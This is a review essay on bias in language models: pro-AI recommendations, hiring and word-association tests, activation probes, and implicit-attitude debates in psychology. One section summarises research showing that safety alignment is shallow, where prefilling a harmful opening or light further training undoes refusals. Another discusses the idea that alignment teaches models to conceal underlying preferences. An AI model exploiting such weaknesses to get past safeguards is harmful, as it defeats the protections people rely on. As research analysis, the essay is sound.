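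Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When asked for five recommendations on what to study, what career to choose, what kind of company to start or where to invest, the models included AI in 75 percent of their lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows what the right percentage would be, and the prompts asked for the best or most promising options at present, which may have encouraged the models to mention AI.

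The researchers therefore also asked for salary estimates, which they could check against US government records. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 percent for the AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others. In 495 of these pairs, the researchers swapped only the job titles, and the AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 percent. The recorded pay was only 2.7 percent higher for the AI jobs.

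The records are a questionable benchmark because they give the prevailing wage (the usual pay for an occupation in an area), which may differ from what the employer offers. An AI job and a non-AI job matched on occupation, state and pay level will have similar prevailing wages even if the AI job pays much more. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be accurate knowledge of the job market.

A comparison of university programmes avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications programmes had awarded, given details such as the type of institution and the previous year's number. Their estimates were about 28 percent more inflated for AI programmes than for similar programmes in other areas of computing (margin of error 13 to 46 percent), and the gap was in the same direction for all eleven models. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the gap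 was about 15 percent.

These findings do not show that models favour AI because they are AI themselves. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the preference may come from enthusiastic writing about AI in the training text, and that telling a model it is an AI assistant may strengthen it. Researchers could test the second idea by telling a model that it is a human careers adviser and checking whether an AI job title still raises its salary estimates as much.

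## Whether alignment training changes dispositions or only answers

GPT-4 rejects the claim that women are bad at managing people, yet it gives the management workshop to a man named Ben. Alignment training may have taught it the approved answer to questions about women without changing its other choices. Researchers can test this by comparing the base and aligned versions of a model, which differ mainly in that training. Meta, for example, releases both versions of Llama.

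### What would count as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency that holds across many situations. A model's preference for men as managers would look like a disposition if it appeared in unrelated tasks, such as pairing words, assigning workshops and writing stories. Researchers might also be able to detect it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

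Another sign would be that the preference returns easily after further training. Suppose an aligned model needs only 50 training examples to favour Ben again, but 500 to favour Julia as strongly. The preference for Ben was then probably still in the network, and alignment training had only hidden it.

Alignment training could reduce a bias against a group in different ways, and each predicts a different pattern of results.

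| What training changed | Answer to a question about the group | Choice when the prompt names the group | Choice when the prompt only hints at the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Less biased | As before | As before |
| A correction that depends on recognising the group | Less biased | Less biased | As before |
| The preference itself | Less biased | Less biased | Less biased |

### Size, training text and human feedback

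Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models of different sizes with their matched-guise prompts and found that larger models were no less prejudiced against speakers of African American English. They also found that training on human feedback can widen the gap between judgements of a named race and judgements of a dialect. In the lists of adjectives, the gap was widest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained this way.

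The researchers conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism that persists at a deeper level. The lists of adjectives alone do not establish this, because GPT-4 also differs from GPT-2 in size and training text. Raters may also never have seen an answer that depended on a speaker's dialect, in which case the training left such judgements unchanged rather than concealing them.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* varied the training more systematically. For its indirect measure, the model filled two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family", choosing from a list of five men's and five women's names. For the direct measure, it rated its agreement with the completed stereotype, which named the groups. Scores are the share of stereotyped responses, from 0 to 1. The table shows the aligned models' averages over six stereotypes, calculated from the paper's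 scores, and the race score separately.

| Model | Indirect, average | Direct, average | Indirect, race only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The gap is large, but the neutral score differs between the two columns. A model that always picked one man's name and one woman's name, in random order, would score 0.5 on the indirect test. A model that picked any two of the ten names at random would score about 0.28. The race scores fall between or near these figures, so they are not evidence of a racial stereotype. The scores for gender and occupation, between 0.73 and 1, are clearly above chance, although matching women's names with jobs held mostly by women also reflects knowledge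 of who holds those jobs.

The researchers then tested base models in the Llama series, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text had lower direct scores and higher indirect scores. The largest base model scored 0.03 on the direct measure and about 0.72 on the indirect one, so the mismatch existed before alignment training. If the averages cover the same six stereotypes, the aligned version of that model had a higher direct score, 0.21, and a slightly lower indirect score, 0.68. This counts against the view that alignment training creates the gap by suppressing direct answers.

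In the last experiment, the researchers themselves aligned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B using direct preference optimisation, which gives a model pairs of replies and raises the probability of the one people preferred. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. The researchers tested the models every 100 steps. Both models' direct scores fell almost to zero, while their indirect scores stayed within a fixed range.

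This is what we would expect if training changed only answers. But training stopped once one kind of bias had nearly disappeared, so the experiment could not show whether the indirect scores would have changed with more training. The experiment also used very small models and one set of examples. Those examples of harmless replies probably included few choices between names in a sentence, so training on them would have done little to change those choices.

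### Reading "black" as a colour

Alignment training can also worsen a model's score on an indirect test. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts about race. They closely matched the direct and indirect prompts in length and wording. An indirect prompt had the model assign "black" or "white" to words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A direct prompt asked how far it agreed that black was related to "revolver" and white to "wallet".

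The base model agreed with the stereotype 49.6 percent of the time and the aligned model 8.1 percent. In the pairing task, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 64.1 percent in the base model to 91.4 percent in the aligned model. The base model's agreement rate is hard to interpret, since a model that did not follow the instructions might also agree about half the time.

Sun and colleagues then changed the prompts to make the meaning of "black" clearer. When they added a phrase that marked the words as colours, the aligned model's score was 93.6 percent, almost the same as before. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the score fell to 38.5 percent. An unbiased model would score 50 percent, so with names the aligned model was slightly biased in the opposite direction. It seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours in the original prompts.

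They looked for evidence of this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with a technique called activation patching. They recorded the model's activations for the word "black" in a pairing prompt and inserted them into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the insertion raised or lowered the probability of each answer and averaged the changes over all layers:

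blindness = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

A positive score means the activations pushed the answer towards "color". The aligned model scored 0.188 for the ordinary prompts, 0.189 for prompts explicitly about colour and −0.345 for prompts with names. This supports the idea that the model treats the ordinary prompts as about colour.

The base model scored −0.022 for the ordinary prompts, which Sun and colleagues take to mean that it represents both meanings of "black". But it also scored −0.022 for the prompts about colour and −0.038 for those with names, where the meaning should have been obvious. A test that gives nearly the same result for names and colours may not work well on the base model. The evidence that the aligned model reads "black" as a colour is therefore stronger than the evidence that alignment training caused it to.

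To test the explanation more directly, the researchers next replaced activations in the aligned 8B model with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" while it paired words. The share of stereotyped answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. The model received no further training, so it must already have had some tendency to answer more fairly when the subject was race. Most of the original bias remained.

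Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race had a larger effect, lowering the score to 42.4 percent. When the researchers limited the changes to the early layers, agreement with openly stated stereotypes also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 percent. But the example answers included statements about unequal treatment at work, so the training may have taught the model a new response to race as well as bringing out an existing one. The level of agreement before fine-tuning also shows that alignment training had not given this small model fair direct answers.

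These results are consistent with a correction that depends on the model recognising the group. They also give more reason to doubt that scores for the word "black" measure an attitude to Black people. Sun and colleagues count pairing "black" with "unpleasant" as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers, but it does not establish that the model has a disposition towards Black people.

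### Hiring decisions before and after training

Testing models on hiring decisions avoids the problem of ambiguous words. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten pairs of base and aligned models. They used US labour-market data to generate CVs for 177 occupations, and each CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, and the candidates also differed in education, experience and skills.

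A regression separated these influences. In simplified form, it was

log (p / (1 − p)) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position)

Here p is the probability of choosing a given candidate, and β is the advantage of belonging to a group. The paper reports how much each β changed with alignment training, in absolute terms and as a percentage. We can calculate from these figures how often a model would choose a candidate from each group over an equally qualified candidate from the comparison group, ignoring position effects.

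| Candidate | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black, against White | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Alignment training therefore changed choices as well as answers to questions about groups. This is strong evidence against the view that it changes only answers, at least when the prompt names the group. It also seems unlikely that the training merely hid a bias against Black applicants, because the base models showed no such bias on this task. Human employers do show this bias. In a review of 169 experiments, which the researchers use for comparison, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones.

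Wang and colleagues say that alignment training "amplifies" the effects of group membership, by 396 percent for women, 413 percent for Black candidates and 152 percent for disabled candidates. The percentages are large partly because the starting effects were tiny. The CVs also had very little influence on the base models' choices. If a model picks at random in three-quarters of cases, its preferences will look much weaker overall than they are in the remaining quarter. Training that made the model use the CVs would then strengthen every effect.

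This seems to be part of what happened. The weight on qualifications became about 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, the advantage for women 5 times as large, and the penalty for disability 2.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women grew by 10 to 50 percent, while the disability penalty shrank by 25 to 45 percent. An employer who uses the aligned model still gets the larger absolute effects, but the figures do not show that alignment training made models give disability more weight than qualifications.

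Training also changed how the models used the information in a CV. The aligned models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, though the gain was smallest for disabled candidates. But when a CV left out work experience, and with it the candidate's general skills, training introduced a penalty for all three groups. Because the effect depended on what the CV included, it is difficult to describe as a single new preference for or against these groups.

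To find out why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Of 110,295 examples, 5.8 percent mentioned gender, 5.1 percent race and 4.6 percent disability. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race. The smaller share of examples about disability is a plausible cause, but a comparison of three groups in one data set cannot confirm it. Researchers could test it by adding examples about disability, repeating the training and measuring the hiring penalty again.

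### Group preferences in a model's activations

Activations can reveal a difference that a model's answers do not. An early warning came from word vectors. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, 2019) showed that methods meant to remove gender bias from the vectors hid it without removing it. For example, a method may make "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" but leave it close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser". A program that uses the vectors can still pick up the association from those neighbours.

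Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, extended this work to language models that had learned to follow instructions. They wanted to measure preferences even when a model declined to state one. To do this they trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. The probe first learned to tell which of two harmless items a model treated as more positive or larger, such as "happy" and "sad" or two numbers:

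log (p / (1 − p)) = θ · (h₁ − h₂)

The vectors h₁ and h₂ are the model's activations for the two items, and θ is the direction the probe learns. Probes were most accurate in the middle layers, so the researchers used those layers. They then applied the same θ to pairs such as a European and an African country. Mistral 7B declined to compare the countries, but the probes favoured the European country in 65.6 percent of pairs.

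Two sets of comparisons show how training affected these results. The first compares WizardVicuna 13B with an uncensored version that had no safety training. The second compares GPT-J, an older base model, with a version trained further on posts from a far-right 4chan board. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the probes favoured the first group.

| Groups | WizardVicuna | Uncensored version | GPT-J | GPT-J after 4chan posts |
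|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western over Eastern countries | 62.2 | 61.3 | 48.0 | 62.4 |
| European over African countries | 56.1 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 67.3 |
| Left-wing over right-wing ideologies | 61.1 | 65.3 | 71.3 | 44.7 |
| Female over male job titles | 60.4 | 53.2 | 57.7 | 46.0 |

The average distance from 50 percent, over all the comparisons including religion, was 7.8 points for WizardVicuna and 8.6 for its uncensored version, so safety training seems to have made little overall difference to the preferences that the probes detected. Training GPT-J further on posts from 4chan did change its preferences, and even reversed those on politics and job titles. GPT-J had no alignment training to undo, so the change did not bring back a hidden preference. Further training can therefore change preferences inside a model, so if safety training leaves them in place, it is not because they are fixed.

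The probe results have two weaknesses. A probe has to favour one item in each pair, and even an irrelevant direction in the activations will rarely favour each of two lists of countries exactly half the time. Tang and colleagues' statistical test also overstates the significance of the results, because it treats each pair as independent evidence. The comparison of Western and Eastern countries contains 7,866 pairs but only 195 countries, so a tilt of a few points could come from how the network represents a handful of them.

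A probe may detect a preference that plays no part in the model's decisions. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect on decisions. They changed one label on the first of two CVs, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this pushed the activations at each layer towards the answer "1", which selects that candidate. At the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, alignment training changed this push by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. The changes in the early layers were close to zero.

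The last layer directly determines whether the model answers "1" or "2", so its figures largely duplicate the hiring results, and the earlier layers are more informative. Averaged over all layers, the change was +0.184 for race, +0.094 for gender and +0.049 for disability. Training had therefore altered how the network processed these labels before it reached an answer. Disability again gained least, though its average change was positive.

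### Training that acts on the first words

Training can change a model's answers without changing much else by affecting only how they begin. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that aligned models differed from their base versions mostly in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests. When the researchers started a base model's reply with a standard refusal, the model usually went on to refuse. When they started an aligned model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, the model often continued it.

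A language model predicts each token from all the text before it. If the reply begins "I cannot", the most likely continuation is a refusal, even if the model has had no safety training. Training can therefore make a model refuse by raising the probability of a few opening words, and a small amount of further training can lower that probability again.

This may help explain why direct answers change more than word pairings do. A reply to a question about women managers can open with "I disagree", and the rest follows from that. A reply to a word-association prompt starts with the first pair of words, so it has no such opening for training to change. This explanation is only a possibility, because Qi and colleagues studied harmful requests, not preferences between groups. Researchers could test it by starting an aligned model's reply to the question about women managers with "I agree, because"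 and checking whether the rest of the reply supports the stereotype or retracts the statement.

### Obvious bias and bias in business language

*Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* (2026), by Tristan Botelho of the Yale School of Management and colleagues, tests whether a model's fairness depends on how obvious the bias is. The researchers had GPT evaluate startup pitches that differed only in the founder's name, which suggested a gender and race. In 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not consistently give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It avoided ranking them last but did not make them more likely to win.

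To see how both can happen, suppose GPT ranks four equally good pitches many times. An even-handed judge would rank each founder first 25 percent of the time and last 25 percent of the time. If GPT ranks a Black founder last only 15 percent of the time but still first 25 percent of the time, that founder comes second or third 60 percent of the time instead of 50. If only the winner gets funding, the founder is no more likely to be funded than before.

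In further experiments, GPT evaluated pitches alongside a second opinion that imitated a biased human judge. It corrected open bias about the founder's identity more readily than bias presented as neutral criticism of the business, but its corrections were limited in both cases. Botelho and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, meaning the model suppresses open discrimination without changing how it evaluates the pitches.

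The result supports the idea that GPT corrects for bias only when it recognises it, but another explanation is possible. A good judge should ignore a comment that a woman should not run a company, because it contains no information about the business, but should give some weight to a comment that the market is too small, because it could be true. Treating the two comments differently is a sign of bias only to the extent that GPT could tell from the pitch that the business criticism was unfounded. The names themselves did not lower scores, so the study does not show that GPT's neutral wording concealed a penalty for minority founders.

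### Reversed tilts and newer models

In some indirect tests, models' choices go against traditional stereotypes, which would not be expected if alignment training had only taught them to give fair answers to direct questions. Karvonen and Marks found that the models they tested in realistic hiring prompts favoured Black applicants and women, and Rozado found that the models he tested slightly favoured women when the outcome was good. Wang and colleagues' comparison with base models suggests that alignment training produced at least part of this reversal.

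These tilts could still come from a correction that depends on recognising the group. In the hiring experiments, the models could infer race from applicants' names, and Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by adjusting the activations for race. Dialect may be less likely to trigger the same correction. That would explain why GPT-4 could judge racial groups almost equally when a prompt named them and still convict speakers of African American English more often. If training had removed the prejudice altogether, the model should treat both cases alike.

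Newer models sometimes show hardly any association effect, as with GPT-5 on Cohen and Kincaid's sorting task and Claude Opus 4.1 on some word-association tests when it reasoned first. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 still had high scores for Dutch street slang in a test that kept reasoning to a minimum.

The effect of reasoning could come from a correction that works only when the model writes some text first, or from a preference that has only partly changed. Outside researchers cannot compare these models before and after alignment training because the companies have not released base versions, but they can compare the same model with and without reasoning, and with the group named or only hinted at. If the model is fair to a hinted-at group only when it reasons, the association is probably still there.

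## What an indirect score reveals

Whether an association is "still there" in a model depends on what an indirect score measures. Psychologists have argued about this since they began scoring people indirectly, and part of the argument is about the word "implicit".

### Three meanings of "implicit"

In 1995 Greenwald and Banaji defined an implicit attitude as a trace of past experience that influences people's judgements but that they cannot correctly identify by introspection. *Implicit?* (Corneille and Hütter, 2020) reviewed how attitude researchers have used the word since and found three main meanings. Suppose Anna's race IAT score favours White people. A researcher who says Anna has an implicit preference may mean only that they inferred it from her key presses, without asking her. They may mean that her reaction was automatic, for example fast or unintended. Or they may mean that her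 memory links White people with pleasantness, without her holding any belief she could put into a sentence.

One of these claims can be true without the others. People tend to like things more if they have seen them before. This is a standard example of an influence people don't notice, yet psychologists usually demonstrate it with ordinary ratings, which are a direct measure. Conversely, Anna could answer an indirect test deliberately. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* (2021) adds that indirect tests vary so much that they may have little in common beyond being indirect.

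Corneille and Hütter recommend that attitude researchers stop using the word "implicit". When it means only "indirect", it describes the test and not the mind, and the form of the test cannot establish any stronger meaning. Researchers also switch between meanings. Corneille and Hütter point out that the abstract of Greenwald and Lai's review refers to attitudes of which people may lack awareness, while its conclusion advises against reading "implicit" as "unconscious". Similarly, Bai and colleagues describe people's implicit biases as unconscious in their introduction but later warn that indirect tests do not assess consciousness, and their test supports only the more cautious statement.

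### Whether people know their own scores

If people had no access to their implicit attitudes, they should be unable to predict their IAT scores. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five tests about social groups before taking them. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 17 replications by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, reports that people could predict which tests would show a stronger preference and which a weaker one. This was true whether the researchers described the scores as true attitudes or as associations learned from the culture.

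People might predict their own scores by guessing how most others score. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, tested this with five IATs on gender stereotypes. Participants' predictions matched their own scores better than other participants' predictions or the typical pattern did, so they seemed to know something about themselves as well as about common stereotypes.

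Goedderz (2023) reports that the same people systematically underestimated and mislabelled their scores, and that IAT results often surprise people. This is weaker evidence of an unconscious attitude than it seems, because labels such as "strong" follow a statistical convention that nobody can work out by introspection.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on a model. They would ask it to predict which words it will pair together in a separate conversation, then check whether it predicts its own pairings more accurately than those of other models.

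### Scores that describe situations

In 2017 Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed that IAT scores reflect situations more than individuals. They think a score depends on which ideas come easily to mind at that moment, which depends on a person's surroundings as well as on the person. Their reply to critics, *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021), describes their analysis of a study in which students at 18 universities took an implicit test of racial bias more than once. Individuals' earlier and later scores correlated at only .25, but campuses' earlier and later averages correlated at .72.

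This can happen even if campuses differ very little. Suppose the campus accounts for 1 percent of the variance in scores, lasting differences between students for 24 percent, and momentary influences for 75 percent. One student's two scores have the first 25 percent in common, so they correlate at .25. Averaging 200 students divides the variance from individuals by 200, but leaves the variance from the campus unchanged. The correlation between a campus's two averages is then

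r = (1 + 24/200) / (1 + 24/200 + 75/200) = 1.12 / 1.495 ≈ .75

When Payne and colleagues randomly reassigned the students to different campuses, the correlation between campus averages fell to about the level for individuals, so real differences between campuses must have contributed to the original, higher correlation. In other research, they found higher average scores in US counties where enslaved people made up more of the population in 1860.

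Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that averaging merely removes measurement error and that bias still belongs to individuals. They removed the highest scorers from campuses with high averages and the lowest scorers from those with low averages, and the campus averages became less stable. Payne and colleagues reply that a student may score high because of the campus, for instance because they walk past a Confederate monument every day. Removing that student also removes part of the campus's effect, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two views.

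Connor and Evers also found that scores on the public IAT website were slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays. The averages for each day of the week had a retest correlation of .95, although the day explained only about 0.01 percent of the variation in individual scores. An average can therefore be very stable even when the effect behind it is tiny. Payne and colleagues accept this but think even a tiny effect could matter across a whole country.

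### Whether indirect tests are worth keeping

Machery (2021) is more pessimistic. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, he argues that after 30 years serious problems remain with the validity, reliability and predictive power of indirect measures, and with the claim that implicit attitudes cause behaviour. He also criticises psychologists for promoting unproven theories to policymakers.

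In *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?*, Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022) concede that the mental content behind the scores is not unconscious and that there is no evidence of separate implicit and explicit attitudes. In their view, Machery's objections defeat only the idea that an indirect test measures a stable, hidden attitude. They treat a test response as a behaviour that people produce quickly and without much thought. If the response depends on what comes to mind at the time, scores should vary between occasions and predict later behaviour poorly.

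This also changes how to interpret the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues, in which changes in scores did not account for changes in behaviour. If sorting words is a behaviour like any other, changing how people sort words need not change how they treat job applicants, unless the change affects something that both depend on. This reply is coherent, but if it is right, the tests are less useful, because a score that depends on the moment and the setting does little to predict what someone will do next month. Gawronski and colleagues cite evidence that scores become more stable when the test includes the same relevant context each time, which suggests that people differ consistently within a setting but not necessarily across settings.

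### Four readings of a dissociation in a model

Gawronski and colleagues treat people's responses as behaviours that may or may not share a cause. We can treat a model's word pairings and hiring decisions the same way, since both are its outputs. When a model's direct and indirect results disagree, there are at least four possible explanations.

| Reading | Why the results differ | What it predicts |
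|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference | Alignment training taught the model to conceal a preference that it still has | The gap appears after alignment training, and naming the group makes the preference harder to detect |
| Word statistics | The model links words that occur together, without a general attitude to what they name | Gaps appear even for words that nobody has a reason to be cautious about, and scores depend on the label used |
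| Compliance | The prompt asks for associations, so the model supplies them | Unprejudiced people would give similar answers, and scores fall if the prompt makes clear that an even split is acceptable |
| Prompt-dependent behaviour | The model learned to respond differently to different kinds of prompt | Indirect tests also disagree with each other, and training on one kind of prompt mostly changes answers to that kind |

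### Evidence for a hidden preference

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that alignment trains models to conceal their true representations, and that indirect tests may expose them. They compare this to memory research, where psychologists cannot see the links between ideas and have to infer them from behaviour. For example, people are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly. The usual explanation is that they remember singing as a fact about canaries and flying as a fact about birds, which takes an extra step to reach.

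The dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues are the best evidence for this reading. GPT-4 associated a person described as Black with words such as "brilliant" and a speaker of African American English with words such as "ignorant". We would expect this contrast if training had only taught the model what to say about race.

Other findings count against the concealment explanation. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, the largest Llama base model had a low direct score and a high indirect one before alignment training could have taught it to conceal anything. In the hiring study by Wang and colleagues, the base models showed little preference between men and women or between Black and White candidates, so there was little bias to conceal. Oldenhof and colleagues found that naming the slang and the ethnic groups raised the models' scores, whereas a model hiding an association should have become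 more careful.

### Evidence for word statistics

A model's output can depend on how common a word is, even when that is irrelevant to the task. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in writing. This difference is not good evidence that GPT-4 has an attitude to the number 30.

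People may also learn associations from how words are used together. Apsel and Jones describe a growing view in psychology that people's implicit biases come from automatically tracking which things occur together, whatever they personally believe. In support of this view, Hauser and Schwarz (2022) found that people rated words such as "cause" as neutral but associated them with unpleasant things on an indirect test. Apsel and Jones later found the same gap in models. People have no reason to hide their opinion of the word "cause", so direct ratings and indirect scores can differ even when people aren't hiding anything.

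This reading also explains why Bai and colleagues found high scores for the labels "black" and "white" but not for typical family names. It explains the hiring results less well. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black applicants and women, which one would not expect from the stereotypes in ordinary text. Nor can word statistics explain the preference for the invented model Kingo, which did not appear in the training text.

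Even if word statistics fully explained why GPT-4 gives the management workshop to Ben, Julia would still not get it. But the explanation would affect what we expect in other tasks. A bias that comes from the words "wedding" and "office" may disappear when the task uses other words or gives the model more information, while a general attitude to women should persist.

### Evidence for compliance

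If a model takes the word-association task to be showing which name goes with which word, a stereotyped answer is correct. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o not to answer randomly, which ruled out one of the few fair ways to do the task.

The best evidence for this reading comes from people. When Oldenhof and colleagues gave a version of the test to 40 Dutch speakers, the average score was 0.84 on the same scale from −1 to 1. Each test contained only six slang words and their standard Dutch equivalents, so people could easily spot the pattern and apply it on purpose. Telling them that the test was about slang and ethnic background did not change the average score. The researchers concluded that the test mainly measured explicit attitudes indirectly.

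This leads them to caution more generally that an indirect task can reveal an association without showing that an implicit attitude lies behind it. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with people's IAT scores.

In the Dutch study, the models' answers varied more from word to word than people's did, and naming the categories raised the models' scores. The increase would fit compliance if the models had not fully recognised the pattern until the prompt made it explicit. People's scores were already close to the maximum, so naming the categories could not have raised them much.

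Compliance cannot explain results from tests that do not ask for associations. In Hofmann and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 convicted speakers of African American English more often, although it judged one defendant at a time and had no words to match. Karvonen and Marks's models also judged each CV separately. A simple test of whether compliance explains the word-pair scores would be to tell the model that any division of the words is acceptable, including an even one. If the score fell to about zero, the high scores would mostly reflect how the model understood the task. The self-preference tests raise a similar doubt, because a model told that it is ChatGPT may be playing a role.

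### Evidence for prompt-dependent behaviour

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica Hullman writes that the findings in an early version of Bai and colleagues' paper should not surprise anyone. She explains that alignment training adds a small amount of data with a strong influence. This changes how the model responds to prompts like those in the added data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other prompts. There are so many ways to write a prompt that someone looking for a biased answer can probably find one.

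Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same associations for direct and indirect tasks, which fits this view. Different prompts may just draw on those associations differently.

Disagreements among indirect tests support this reading. Rewording a decision reversed GPT-4's bias on gender and power, and the three writing tasks in Lum and colleagues' study gave different results for the same model. Sun and colleagues' aligned Llama model mostly followed the stereotype when the labels were "black" and "white", but went slightly against it when they were names such as DeShawn and Jake.

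However, training on one kind of prompt can change a model's responses to other kinds. When Sun and colleagues trained the small Llama model on ambiguous uses of "black" and "white", it also agreed much less often with openly stated stereotypes. Wang and colleagues found that alignment training changed models' hiring choices and the weight they gave to qualifications, even though choosing between CVs is unlike most safety training. Hullman is right that such changes aren't guaranteed, but they can spread further than her account suggests.

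This reading is also hard to refute because it is consistent with almost any pattern of disagreement. The reading would be more useful if researchers predicted which prompts a given set of training examples would affect, then ran the training to check. So far it works better as a reason to distrust any single test than as an explanation of a particular result.

### Knowing a stereotype and acting on it

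One objection to all these tests is that a model needs to know stereotypes. A model that had never learned the link between women and housework could not recognise a sexist job advert or explain one in a history lesson. Bai and colleagues therefore do not treat a score of zero as ideal, since it might indicate a "race-blind" model. Hullman adds that many associations with gender are accurate and harmless, such as the link between women and yoga, and that a model should know men have historically worked outside the home more often than women.

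She also doubts that developers can remove unwanted associations cleanly. She mentions a model that stopped using the name Harry after researchers trained it to forget Harry Potter. A developer who tried to erase every link between women and the home might get a model that no longer understood what a sexist joke was about.

The objection is right that knowledge of stereotypes is worth keeping, but that does not justify high scores. A model can know that people associate weddings with women and still divide a list of words evenly between Julia and Ben. When Apsel and Jones switched on reasoning in Claude Opus 4.1, its average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. They had not retrained the model, so it presumably still knew the stereotypes.

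It is also unsafe to infer bias from a high score, because the model may only know a stereotype and have taken the prompt as a request for it. The important question is whether the model uses the stereotype when it should not. Hullman suggests judging a demonstration of bias by how often people are likely to set the task, and by how the model compares with alternatives, such as leaving the task to people. By the first criterion, evidence from CV screening matters more than evidence from word lists, because employers use models to screen CVs and few people need a list of words divided between Julia and Ben.

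### Whether a model is more like a person or a crowd

Payne and colleagues' view seems to suit language models. A model learns from text by a very large number of people, so its answers combine what many of them wrote. On this view, an indirect score for a base model describes the writing it learned from, just as a county's average score describes the county.

The comparison is limited because the crowd is not a fair sample. Oldenhof and colleagues cite research showing that the automatic filters developers use to remove low-quality text are especially likely to discard writing in non-standard varieties of a language. A model may therefore learn about a dialect disproportionately from people who do not speak it. Alignment training then changes the model according to one company's choices, a step that campus averages do not go through.

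A model's situation also includes its prompt, and changing the prompt can change the results a good deal. The models gave less stereotyped answers about Straattaal when prompted to answer as someone who uses it. Löhr and colleagues found that political answers shifted when the questions were in another language.

But models also differ from one another when the prompt stays the same. In the test of Dutch slang, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and Qwen3 30B scored 0.05. This looks like a trait, although Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the larger models may just know the slang better. The differences do not always carry over to other tasks. In Bai and colleagues' study, larger models tended to have higher word-association scores, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. Of the views developed for people, Gawronski and colleagues' fits these results best. On their view, differences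 should be consistent within a setting but may not hold in another.

Researchers can test this more thoroughly with models than with people, since they can give every model every prompt as often as they like and no model remembers the previous run. The score of model i on prompt j can then be split into parts:

sᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + pⱼ + (mp)ᵢⱼ + e

μ is the overall average, mᵢ is the model's general tendency, pⱼ is the effect of the prompt, (mp)ᵢⱼ is the effect specific to this pairing of model and prompt, and e is chance. If the m terms vary most, the trait-based view is right and it makes sense to call one model more biased than another. If the p terms vary most, the scores mainly reflect the prompts, as the situation-based view would suggest. If the (mp) terms vary most, a developer has to test each model on the task it will do.

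The result would depend on which prompts the researchers included. Hullman asks whether an effect should be measured against variation over prompts, training runs or models, and points out that there is no agreed standard. Running the tests more often would not solve this problem, because with enough runs a model's average can become as stable as the weekday averages on the IAT website, even if the tilt is too small to affect any decision.
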